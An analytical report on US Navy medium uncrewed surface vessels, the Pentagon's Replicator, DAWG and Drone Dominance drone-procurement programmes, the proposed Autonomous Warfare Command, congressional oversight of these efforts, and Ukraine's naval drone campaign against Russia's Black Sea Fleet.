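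*Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026) gave the Senate the fullest account of how uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) would fit into the Navy's fleet. At the time, Rebecca Gassler ran the Navy's purchases of robotic systems and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque directed surface warfare. They compared USVs to the Scouting Force of cruisers and destroyers that the Navy set up a century ago. USVs would scout, screen, harass and wear down the enemy, while crewed warships would supply the mass to finish the fight. A new class of crewed frigate would take the missions that need people, and the Navy would accept more risk with USVs. This is close to the mix of two classes that Hughes recommended. It also makes carrying missiles secondary to scouting for USVs, which weakens any argument for them based on the number of missile cells they carry.

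### One container of missiles

Almost everything a medium USV carries will come in shipping containers. The Navy's most likely launcher fills a forty-foot container and fires the same Tomahawk and SM-6 missiles as a destroyer. The Navy has also been working to put it on crewed ships and on land, according to TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again*. The Navy could therefore move a launcher from a crewed ship to an uncrewed one during a deployment.

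Workers would move the container at a dock. Gassler told DefenseScoop, in *Navy creating new marketplace for maritime drones* (2026), that a crane lifts containers on and off "just like a container ship" and that workers then attach standard connectors. A USV has no sailors to secure the container or check the connections, so people from the shore or another ship have to do it. After the vessel fires its four missiles, it needs the crane and the team again to reload.

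The loaded vessel may sail with a carrier strike group, with a smaller group of warships or alone. A destroyer can defend it by staying close, but this makes both ships easier to find and the fleet less dispersed. If the destroyer leaves, up to eight long-range missiles travel with nobody aboard to guard them. Navy documents allow both arrangements without specifying which would be normal for an armed vessel.

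Neither the 2025 solicitation nor Gassler and Trinque name the officer who would order a launch. The solicitation places the control station ashore or on another ship. Gassler and Trinque say that crewed ships will keep command of uncrewed systems in the hardest combat conditions, which suggests that the order would pass through a nearby warship. On a destroyer, the team that carries out the order is aboard and can deal with a missile that fails to leave its cell, but a USV's team is elsewhere and depends on a data link.

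The Navy tested part of this arrangement in 2021, when it fired an SM-6 from a containerised launcher aboard Ranger, a Ghost Fleet Overlord ship that can sail with or without a crew. The single shot showed that the launcher works on such a ship, but not whether a scattered group of vessels could load, aim and fire together under attack.

### How two programmes became one, and then another

In 2025 the Navy merged its Large and Medium USV programmes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft programme. It asked companies for up to three designs, defined by what they could carry rather than by their length or weight. The Congressional Research Service reprints the requirements.

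| 2025 design | Minimum load | Weight of each container | Range and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Two forty-foot containers | 36.3 tonnes | 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots or more, with 25 tonnes aboard |
| High-capacity | Four forty-foot containers | 36.3 tonnes | As far and as fast as practicable |
| Single-payload | One twenty-foot container | 24 tonnes | As far and as fast as practicable |

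The Navy's required range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots is slightly more than the distance from San Diego to Hawaii and about half the distance to Japan, so a baseline vessel travelling at that speed would have to refuel on the way across the Pacific. The Navy set that range for a load of 25 tonnes, but two full containers weigh 72.6 tonnes, so a design could meet the requirement and still fall short of 2,500 nautical miles when fully loaded.

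In March 2026, less than a year after the programme began, the Navy cancelled it and announced the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel Family of Systems. TWZ found many of the new minimum requirements similar or identical to those for the baseline design, including the same range, speed and load. The Navy changed its buying process more. It had planned to pay several companies to develop prototypes and then choose among them. It now asked companies to have their vessels, or at least their navigation software on substitute boats, ready for sea tests by the end of September. A company that passed would receive $15 million and could win a production order without another competition.

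Gassler gave two reasons for the change. The old programme served one specific mission, and the Navy had since found more uses for the vessels. Companies had also built boats with their own money, so the Navy would save about a year by skipping the prototype stage. Some firms that had designed vessels for the cancelled programme were dismayed, Navy Times (2026) reports, though Gassler said that all of them supported the change. In July two companies sued the Navy, alleging that it had unfairly excluded them (Ceder, 2026, *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out*).

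Gassler's case for speed is reasonable after a decade of prototypes. But skipping a stage means that faults a prototype would have revealed may now appear in vessels the Navy has already ordered.

### The September order and the October deployment

The Navy announced the first production order at the end of September 2026. Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic will each build 10 medium USVs "at an average procurement cost of $40 million per vessel", according to the Navy statement quoted in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026). The first vessels are due by September 30, 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027.

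According to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026), the preceding sea tests examined how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, whether it obeyed the international rules for avoiding collisions, and whether it could complete a long mission. Under the March guidance, the tests took six days and mixed real vessels with simulated ones. The listed tests mostly concerned seamanship, and none covered firing a weapon or operating under attack.

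The order is part of a larger plan for 81 medium USVs by fiscal year 2031, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Selects 7 Contenders for the MUSV Program*, although the article's yearly figures add up to 83. The plan puts 36 in the 2026 budget and no more than 12 in any later year. Senator Roger Wicker told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the Navy's commitment was inadequate because Congress had provided $5 billion for uncrewed maritime systems, but the shipbuilding plan contained no money for small vessels.

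The Navy is already considering vessels beyond these 30. Fabey reports in *US Navy intends to release a MUSV request for prototype proposal* that in July it planned a request for a high-capacity medium USV to carry supplies. This plan partly revives the largest of the 2025 designs. In September the Navy invited proposals for a second round of medium vessels. These need to carry only two twenty-foot containers, so a vessel could qualify without room for the forty-foot missile launcher. Such a vessel would suit the scouting role better than the magazine role.

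Two weeks after the order, the Navy reported its first deployment of a USV of this size with a carrier strike group. Vincent reports that Cao said the carrier Theodore Roosevelt's group had sailed on October 8 with a "medium-sized" vessel, which he called "large-size" a moment later. According to other accounts, the carrier left San Diego in late September. The Navy declined to name the vessel, but Leidos, which built Seahawk, had said on September 8 that Seahawk was operating with the group, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026).

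Seahawk is a prototype from 2021, not one of the vessels on order. It was delivered unarmed, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not disclosed what it carries now, so Cao's remark about guns may fit later vessels better. The Navy can still learn a good deal from the deployment about keeping a small uncrewed ship running far from home.

### Nobody aboard to repair anything

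Sailors on a crewed ship spend much of their time on maintenance, such as changing filters, stopping leaks and restarting machines that have shut down. With nobody aboard a USV to do this work, a blocked fuel filter can end the mission. Designers can install spare machinery and sensors that warn of trouble, but once the spares have failed, someone has to travel to the vessel or tow it home. The Navy also wants operators to have an emergency stop that shuts down the engines. This may prevent a collision, but it leaves the vessel drifting, and someone then has to collect it.

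To address this problem, Congress required in the defence act of December 2025 that any contract to build medium or large USVs include a demonstration lasting at least 720 continuous hours (30 days) without any maintenance or repair. The builder can choose to demonstrate either the main propulsion system or the electrical system. The Navy may not accept a vessel until the Navy secretary certifies that the demonstration succeeded. Until then, it must withhold at least 20 per cent of the contract financing, or 10 per cent for a small business.

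The rule is demanding, but it does not cover the steering, radar, navigation software or missile launcher. The test can also take place on land, without waves or salt spray, if the equipment represents what the vessel will carry. The Navy's second-round requirements cover the whole vessel but ask for only 10 days of uncrewed operation, a third of the test's length.

A single successful run is also weak evidence of reliability. If breakdowns occur at random and M is the average number of hours between them, the chance of running for t hours without a breakdown is e^(−t/M). Machinery that breaks down every 1,039 hours on average has an even chance of passing a 720-hour test. If the Navy sent 30 vessels with such machinery to sea for a month, about 15 would break down. For 95 per cent of the vessels to get through the month, the average would have to be about 14,000 hours, or 19 months. One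 test cannot distinguish between these cases, but many repeated runs or years of service records could.

Leidos has aimed for more than the law requires. When Seahawk was delivered, a company executive said that every mechanical and electrical system aboard could run for months without maintenance or a crew. The deployment with the Roosevelt is a better test of the design than the manufacturer's description.

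The same defence act barred the Navy from ordering the first block of Modular Attack Surface Craft until its secretary certified that they would be built purely as uncrewed vessels, without support systems for people. In July 2025 the Navy had listed accommodation for eight people, for up to 14 days, among the features it would like on the two larger designs. Berths would let a trials team or a repair party live aboard. Congress set the condition because berths also require fresh water, toilets, ventilation and safety equipment, which cost money, take up room and can break.

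Three months later the Navy cancelled that programme. The ban names only the first block of Modular Attack Surface Craft, so as worded it does not apply to the 30 vessels ordered in September. The 720-hour rule does apply to them, because it covers any programme for medium or large USVs. It is also the more important of the two rules, because the lack of berths matters little if the machinery is reliable. Unreliable machinery would need more repairs at sea, which are harder without berths because the repair party has to live on another ship and cross over when the weather allows.

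### Do uncrewed ships save people?

A USV has no crew, compared with about 300 people on a destroyer, but people still have to control, maintain, load, refuel and guard it. Gassler and Trinque told senators that uncrewed vessels would go through the same cycle of maintenance, training and certification as the rest of the fleet, and would need their own personnel and infrastructure, but they gave no numbers. In 2022 the Defense Daily article *GAO Says Navy’s Unmanned Vessel Plans Need To Better Plan Out Efforts* reported that the Navy was not estimating all the costs of such vessels. In June 2026 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, wrote that unclear responsibilities for robotic systems were still causing inefficiency and confusion.

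A rough calculation, based on assumptions rather than Navy figures, shows how staffing depends on the number of vessels each watch can control and the number of maintainers each vessel needs. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts, leave and training, so a control watch of two needs ten. The twelve USVs that together carry as many missiles as a destroyer would need 216 people if each had its own control watch and eight maintainers. If one watch could control four vessels, the total would fall to 126. If each vessel had its own watch and needed sixteen maintainers, it would rise to 312, slightly more than the destroyer's crew.

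The comparison is imperfect. The figure of 300 leaves out the shipyard workers and shore staff that the destroyer also needs. But the destroyer's crew can hunt submarines, shoot down missiles and board suspect ships, which the people who run the USVs could not do with a container of missiles.

Refuelling and guarding an uncrewed vessel takes work from the crews of other ships. In September 2026 the Navy released pictures of the destroyer USS Chafee practising refuelling with Seahawk, which followed astern. Sailors on the receiving ship normally connect the hose, so an uncrewed vessel needs either an automatic coupling or a party sent across. The Navy requires its new medium vessels to take on 2,000 gallons a minute, which would fill a tank the size of Seahawk's (14,000 gallons) in seven minutes, but the warship has to slow down and meet the vessel each time.

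An uncrewed vessel is also easy to steal. In August 2022 an Iranian ship was towing a small American sailing drone in the Gulf, and released it only after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A vessel carrying Tomahawk missiles would need better protection, and sailors would probably have to provide it.

The Navy is considering USVs that contractors own and operate. That would take some of the people who run and maintain them off the Navy's payroll, but the contractors would still have to employ people to do the work. The argument that USVs keep people out of danger is therefore stronger than the argument that they reduce the number of people needed. Even if twelve USVs needed as many people as a destroyer, most of those people could work ashore or on ships farther from the enemy, and a missile that sank a USV might kill nobody.

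### What other navies have chosen

Britain, Australia, China and Taiwan face different distances and threats, and their programmes differ accordingly.

The British programme Atlantic Bastion, part of the 2025 defence review, combines uncrewed vessels and sensors with crewed ships and aircraft to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. In December 2025 the government said it planned to start putting equipment in the water in 2026. The programme's task is mainly searching, which suits machines that can stay at sea for a long time, and it does not depend on moving missile launchers onto uncrewed ships.

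Australia has pursued both surface and undersea vessels. In 2024 it announced six Large Optionally Crewed Surface Vessels with 32 missile cells each, four times as many as an American medium USV might carry. They would have room for a crew, a feature that the US Congress tried to exclude. In September 2025 Australia committed A$1.7 billion over five years to a fleet of Ghost Shark large undersea vehicles, and it expected the first to enter service in January 2026. The American undersea programme, Orca, was still in doubt when Australia placed this production order.

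China showed very large undersea vehicles, including one labelled AJX002, at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Outsiders could see the vehicles' size but learned little about their range, reliability or numbers, so at the start of 2026 they had no firm basis for judging whether the AJX002 was an operational weapon or a prototype.

Taiwan expects to fight close to its own shore, so it has less need for ocean-going vessels. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and a small boat launched from the coast can reach an invasion fleet within hours. It does not have to run for 30 days without a mechanic or refuel from a destroyer. Taiwan's state weapons institute has developed a small uncrewed attack boat called Kuai Chi. In January 2026 the defence ministry said a proposed special budget would buy more than 1,000 uncrewed surface vessels, but the opposition-controlled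 legislature still had to approve the money.

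## How thousands of systems are bought and built

The US Navy ordered its 30 medium vessels from three companies and can inspect every hull. Buying drones by the thousand is harder because the buyer needs finished designs, factories that can mass-produce them cheaply, and military units ready to use them. Replicator was the Pentagon's first attempt to do this across all the armed services.

### Hundreds instead of thousands

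New American weapons usually take many years to reach the troops, but Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised that the Replicator initiative would deliver thousands of systems by August 2025. To save time, officials chose drones that companies or the services were already developing, and paid to speed up production.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, ran the effort. It often used a commercial solutions opening, in which officials describe a problem and companies propose products rather than bid to meet a long list of specifications. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024) reports that officials considered more than 500 firms and gave contracts to more than 30. Three-quarters of the winners were not traditional defence contractors.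 The purchases included loitering munitions for the Marines, small scouting drones for the Army, and long-range strike weapons and vessels whose details remain classified.

The first units were using Replicator drones by August 2024, according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now*. In June 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands, and that the Pentagon planned to buy thousands more with its 2026 budget. At the deadline that August, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The Pentagon released little information about the programme, so that figure depends on one person's account. Both statements can be true, because Hegseth was describing progress towards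 deliveries and the former official was counting what had arrived.

### Why Replicator fell short

Money alone does not explain the shortfall. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes, Congress provided $200 million for 2024, and the Pentagon requested another $500 million for 2025, for a total of $1 billion. One of the chosen weapons, the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, costs well over $100,000, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. At $100,000 each, the full $1 billion would have bought 10,000, enough to meet the target, although Replicator also had to pay for software, boats and other aircraft.

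Responsible Statecraft, a magazine whose publisher favours military restraint, summarises the problems that the Wall Street Journal found. Some systems were unfinished or existed only as a concept when officials selected them. A company with an unfinished design had two years to complete it, test it and set up a production line. Other systems were unreliable, cost too much or took too long to make in quantity.

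The drones also fitted poorly into the military's existing command systems. If a drone does not connect to its unit's network, its operators need a separate screen and have to pass on what they see by hand. The Pentagon struggled to find software that could direct large numbers of different drones together. Without it, a force with five types of drone needs separate operators for each type. Officials hired seven companies to work on software for autonomy and control. In the summer of 2025 a software fault caused two uncrewed boats to collide in a test off California, and the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator.

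Replicator had no budget line of its own. Congress normally grants money for named programmes, and the Pentagon has to seek permission to move large sums between them. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article in Defense One, argues that Replicator's managers had to seek this permission repeatedly, and that Congress grew frustrated because it could not see what the drones would cost over their lifetime. Companies also had less reason to expand their factories when next year's orders depended on another programme's money.

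DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) quotes a Senate staff member on a different failure. The staff member said Replicator's managers "were buying assets" but had no coherent way to turn them into trained units that a regional commander could use. Even a drone that works perfectly is of little use to an admiral in the Pacific until someone has trained its operators, stored its batteries and decided which missions it will fly.

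Some of Replicator's problems were predictable. In October 2023 the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's buying system could meet the program's timetable only in very limited circumstances, outside the normal rules. The unfinished designs were the most avoidable problem, since officials could have asked to see a working prototype before choosing a product. Software for mixed groups of drones was a harder problem, and two years may never have been enough to solve it.

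Replicator's defenders reply that it was also meant to change how the Pentagon buys. In November 2024 Hicks said that it was "demonstrably reducing barriers to innovation" and building an ability to deliver new systems "again and again". In Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'*, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, says that the effort continued under a new name, with simulations and live exercises. The large share of new suppliers supports Hicks's argument because it shows that the Pentagon can choose suppliers differently, but it does not show that those suppliers can deliver. Replicator was useful as a trial of new buying methods, but by the deadline the Pentagon had not fielded the thousands of machines that Hicks had promised.

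### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

In 2025 the Pentagon split Replicator in two. Its work on shooting down small drones went to a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The work on attack drones went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which Responsible Statecraft describes as part of US Special Operations Command. DAWG focuses on larger one-way attack drones, which have the range needed in the Pacific, and on small uncrewed boats.

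DAWG's budget for fiscal year 2026 was $225.9 million. For 2027 the White House requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion was in the ordinary annual budget, and the rest was in a proposed reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice.

According to Defense One, one reason for this arrangement is that DAWG did not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit such a sum in one year, and reconciliation money would give it up to five years. Even spread evenly over five years, $53 billion would be $10.6 billion a year, or 47 times DAWG's 2026 budget.

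Congress has been much more cautious. The table shows what had happened to the money by mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year.

| DAWG funding | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million | Allocated |
| Fiscal 2027 request, annual budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | About $53 billion | Requested, passage in doubt |
| House appropriators' 2027 bill | $1 billion | Not law |
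| Senate appropriators' 2027 bill | An additional $3 billion | Draft, not law |

The House Appropriations Committee matched the $1 billion requested in the annual budget and added nothing. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the services. If that is on top of the $1 billion, the total would still be only about 7 per cent of what the White House wanted. The text of the Senate bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was a committee draft dated November 15.

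The reconciliation bill has looked doubtful for months. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that Senate appropriators were making it less likely to pass. That month, both chambers' armed services committees left the administration's whole $350 billion reconciliation request out of their defence policy bills, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 NDAA Highlights*. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that defence officials have said they can adjust their plans if the money does not come.

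The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* does not object to buying drones but criticises paying for them with one-time money, because companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders. Large sums also do not guarantee quick purchases. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the statement notes, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money.

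### Drone Dominance and the price of a small drone

The Pentagon's plan pairs DAWG's larger drones with Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme to buy small one-way attack drones, most of which a soldier steers through a video headset. The programme's managers described it in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on March 5.

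The programme buys in four rounds, six months apart. In the first, at Fort Benning in Georgia, 25 companies brought working drones, and about 100 service members tested them for two weeks. They had two hours of training on each model, then flew missions such as hitting a target 10 kilometres away. They scored the results and said whether they would take the drone to war. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, then planned to order 30,000 drones from the winners at $5,000 each, for delivery within five months. Each later round was to have harder tests, larger orders and lower prices.

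This method deals directly with some of Replicator's problems. A company cannot win with a concept, because soldiers have to fly the product. It also knows the price and quantity before it competes, and the funding has already been enacted. But the first round tested individual drone models, so it did little to solve how to direct mixed groups of drones.

The target is about 300,000 drones by 2027. Under the plans as of March, the first 30,000 would cost $150 million, leaving $950 million for the other 270,000, or about $3,500 each. Metz hoped to reach a price below $2,000 by the end, so the budget would be enough if prices fell steadily. Production would also have to rise steeply, because the second round, planned for August 2026, would add only 50,000 to 60,000 drones, leaving at least 210,000 for the last two rounds.

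The supply of parts may limit production more than money does. American companies have relied heavily on Chinese components, and Metz planned to ban Chinese batteries and motors starting with the second round. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the hearing that only one company, in New Hampshire, made drone propulsion motors in the United States. Metz acknowledged that the company was not yet producing at scale, but expected the new orders to help it expand. Senator Jack Reed asked whether the Pentagon was building real industrial capacity or creating demand that would outstrip supply.

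Even 300,000 drones would not be a large wartime stock. Metz expected units to use up most of them in training within months, and estimated that proper training would consume hundreds of thousands a year. The trained operators and the factories would be the more lasting benefit. Few of these drones would have the range for a war in the Pacific.

### American output beside Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese

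Drone production has no common measure, and the best available figures count different things. The Russian figure comes from the Alabuga factory's own reports, and the others come from the March hearing.

| Country | Best available figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4.5 million in 2025, with 6 million expected in 2026 | All drones, of which 4.4 million in 2025 were small |
| United States | 30,000 planned for the first order, about 300,000 by 2027 | Small attack drones in one programme |
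| Russia | 18,540 to 24,460 a year | Shahed-type drones from one factory |
| China | More than 90 per cent of the world market | Sales of small non-military drones |

The gap between Ukrainian and American drone numbers is too large to come from differences in counting. At 500,000 drones a month, Ukraine would make the first American order in less than two days, and all 300,000 in about 18 days. Ukraine also pays less, about $500 to a few thousand dollars for each small drone. According to Owen West, the senior adviser to Drone Dominance, American forces paid $30,000 to $40,000 for a small drone before the programme, so even $5,000 is a large reduction.

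Ukraine's drone output depends partly on Chinese industry, which has historically supplied most of the components. Ukraine is trying to end that dependence, and the United States wants drones in similar quantities without Chinese parts. Metz did not expect American prices ever to match Chinese ones.

The Russian figure leaves out the small drones Russia uses at the front, so it cannot be compared with Ukraine's total. China's share of civilian sales indicates how much manufacturing it could turn to military use, but is a poor measure of how many military drones it has. West told senators that America's adversaries were making small drones "by the millions", but gave no figure for Russia or China.

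### One manager, then one command

By the summer of 2026 DAWG, Drone Dominance, Task Force 401 and the individual services were all buying drones or defences against them. In July Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). Such a manager can stop two offices from paying for the same thing, but does not train units or lead them in war.

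On September 30 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. American combatant commands normally direct forces that the services have recruited, trained and equipped. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that AutoWarCom would also have "service-like authorities", so that it could buy systems as well as direct operations. US Special Operations Command already has similar powers. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

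Hegseth put West and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, in charge of Project Agincourt, a temporary team to prepare the command. Their November 30 memo sets the timetable, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services to set up careers in robotics |
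| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on powers to buy equipment and other service-like authorities |
| January 7, 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The command needs legislation that Congress has not passed. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would permit, but not require, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star officer. Staff members said it would have limited powers to buy drones from online marketplaces and special powers to test them. The House committee's bill contained no such provision, so negotiators from the two chambers must settle the matter. If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth can delegate only powers he already holds, but doing so could let the command start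 work without the conditions Congress might have attached. The command would still need money, and *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that its start-up funds depend on the reconciliation bill, whose passage is doubtful.

Supporters of a single command want it to take responsibility for turning purchases into usable units, a responsibility the Senate staff member thought no one had in Replicator. They expect to hand this work back to the services eventually. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Ukraine's separate command for uncrewed systems also partly inspired the idea.

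AFA, an association that supports the US Air Force and Space Force, opposes the plan. David Deptula, a retired general at its Mitchell Institute, argues that a command built around one technology would separate drones from the commanders responsible for the outcome of a fight. An admiral defending a strait might have to ask another headquarters for the drones that protect the fleet. Experts quoted in a later article in Responsible Statecraft expect duplication and waste, and the magazine notes that the Pentagon had recently considered cutting its combatant commands from 11 to 8. Deptula's objection would be much stronger if AutoWarCom kept control of its drones in battle than if it trained and equipped units and then lent them to regional commanders.

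### What Congress can see

Legislators usually judge a weapons purchase by its unit cost, which Replicator's critics could not calculate in public. If $1 billion bought 5,000 systems, each cost $200,000 on average, but if it bought 1,000, each cost $1 million, which would be hard to reconcile with the word "attritable".

The Pentagon withheld details of Replicator for operational security, and in August 2024 Hicks asked Congress for "trust". The security concern is serious, because China could use the number and type of drones in the Pacific to plan its defences. Members of Congress can learn classified figures in closed briefings, but they cannot debate them openly, and outside analysts cannot check them. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members also complained that it was hard to get any information about the programme.

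At the March hearing, Senator Angus King asked what a small drone would cost, and Metz answered at once. But when King asked about undersea systems, Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, requested a closed session. Marks gave a similar answer when Senator Mark Kelly asked whether AI had helped to choose targets in the operation against Iran. Kelly then saved two more questions for a closed session, about who had validated the systems and what human oversight existed when a drone selected a target.

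An agency with annual funds has to return to Congress each year and explain what it bought. Five-year funds let it respond to new technology without waiting for the next budget, but they give Congress fewer chances to refuse funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers thought such flexible funding critical to Replicator's success, while others might see it as weakening Congress's constitutional control of spending.

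Faster contracts also give legislators less information. The Defense Innovation Unit often uses agreements exempt from many federal procurement rules, including some that require companies to submit detailed cost data. This helps small firms that have no accounting staff for government contracts, but it leaves officials with less evidence of whether a price is fair. Competition can provide some of that evidence when several companies offer similar drones, but less for a classified weapon with a single manufacturer.

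Congress can still find out more by requiring reports, asking its audit agency to investigate, or withholding money until it gets answers. The Senate appropriators' bill adds new reporting requirements. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation of Replicator in July 2024. The Senate must also confirm AutoWarCom's first commander, so senators can question the nominee.

### Speed and scrutiny

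The case for speed rests mainly on the war in Ukraine. A drone that passes a three-year review may be useless against the jamming it meets when it arrives. Shaheen had heard in Ukraine that manufacturers changed their drones every two weeks, and doubted that the United States could compete with a six-month cycle. Metz replied that six months applied to the physical drone, and that companies might retrain its software nightly or weekly. *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026) cites Rubicon, a Russian drone unit with its own funding, buying and training, as evidence that organising quickly matters as much as owning the technology.

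William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, argues that the real question is how to test new technology adequately before buying it in bulk. The evidence for such scrutiny comes from Replicator, whose managers chose some products before they were ready and lost time as a result. More checking at the start might have made the programme faster.

Drone Dominance suggests that the two aims conflict less than officials sometimes imply. Its managers published their prices, tested the drones in two weeks, and can refuse a company's next order if its drones perform poorly. A mistake in the first round would waste at most about $150 million. DAWG's weapons are larger, more secret and harder to test, so DAWG could not copy every part of this method. But Congress could release the $53 billion in stages, each dependent on test results and deliveries that members had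 seen, even if only in a closed session.

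## What cheap uncrewed systems have done in war

By late 2026 three campaigns had tested cheap uncrewed systems in combat: Ukraine's attacks on the Russian fleet in the Black Sea, the fighting on land and in the air over Ukraine, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Most of the figures come from governments or military units that had reason to exaggerate their successes or hide their losses.

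### The Black Sea

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had about 80 warships and boats in the Black Sea. Ukraine had few, and by early March most of them had been captured by Russia, sunk in combat or scuttled by their crews, according to a timeline by the naval analyst Sutton. Ukraine therefore fought at sea with missiles, aircraft, mines and, from the second half of 2022, small remote-controlled boats carrying explosives.

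BlackSeaNews' *Database of Ukrainian Attacks on Russian Ships*, compiled by a Ukrainian monitoring group, lists 62 successful attacks up to April 2026, usually with the weapon used. The table sorts the attacks by weapon and counts a vessel as destroyed only if the monitoring group expresses no doubt that it was.

| Weapon | Successful attacks | Vessels destroyed | Largest vessels destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
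| Explosive boats | 18 | 9 | A corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship |
| Missiles | 13 | 5 | The cruiser Moskva, two landing ships and a submarine |
| Aerial drones | 22 | 5 | Small patrol boats and landing craft |
| Underwater drone | 1 | 0 | None |
| Mines | 4 | 0 | None |
| Other or unclear | 4 | 3 | A missile corvette |

Missiles sank the most valuable ships, but the boats destroyed more vessels than any other weapon did. Six of the nine they destroyed were small craft or tugs. The other three were the corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergey Kotov, which all sank within five weeks in early 2024.

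Missiles also began the Russian retreat. In April 2022 two of them sank the Moskva, the fleet's flagship, whose air defences had protected the ships around it. Missiles and Turkish-made Bayraktar drones then hit the vessels supplying Snake Island, in the north-west of the sea, and the Russians withdrew from it that summer. The database dates the first boat attack to August 2022 but marks it as uncertain. In September 2023 missiles hit a submarine and a landing ship in dry dock at Sevastopol, in Crimea. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *A sinking fleet* (2026), that strike forced Russia to start moving the fleet east to Novorossiysk.

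The boats made the eastern part of the sea dangerous too. In August 2023 one of them damaged a landing ship at Novorossiysk, more than 700 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. The missiles probably made Russia move its best ships out of Crimea sooner, and the boats gave it much more to fear when it sailed from its new bases.

Ukrainian agencies make larger claims. The ministry says that about 30 per cent of the Black Sea Fleet's combat assets had been destroyed or seriously damaged by early 2026. Military intelligence credits its Magura boats with eliminating nine vessels, three helicopters and two aircraft, according to Charter 97's *Ships, Helicopters And Airplanes* (2025). The table also lists nine vessels, but not the same nine. The intelligence list includes the reconnaissance ship Ivan Khurs, which BlackSeaNews records as damaged rather than destroyed, and by a missile rather than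 a boat. The Magura unit's commander counted 18 vessels in 18 months, including damaged ones, according to Ukrinform's *MAGURA V5 drones hit 18 Russian vessels in 18 months*.

*Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) puts the boats' combat effectiveness at nearly 90 per cent and Russia's losses at 20 times what Ukraine spent on the boats. Neither figure means much unless the council specifies whether it counted boats launched, missions or targets, and how it valued a damaged ship.

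Even Ukrainian sources contradict one another about recent attacks. BlackSeaNews reports that an underwater drone hit a submarine in Novorossiysk on December 15, 2025, the first time a naval drone had struck one. The ministry describes a surface boat hitting a submarine on the same day near Sevastopol, about 300 kilometres away. For a corvette hit in August 2025, the ministry credits underwater drones, while BlackSeaNews credits an aerial drone. In *Ships Sunk in the Black Sea During the Russian-Ukrainian War (2022-2025)*, the Romanian naval scholar Boșneagu sensibly counts a ship as sunk only when several reliable sources confirm it.

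### Russia's response at sea

Besides moving its ships, Russia laid floating barriers across harbour entrances, jammed radio signals and fired light guns at approaching boats. These defences sometimes failed. In November 2023, the Ukrainian ministry says, boats broke through the barriers in a Crimean bay and hit two landing craft at the pier. Jamming and gunfire also failed to save the Sergey Kotov, a patrol ship less than two years old.

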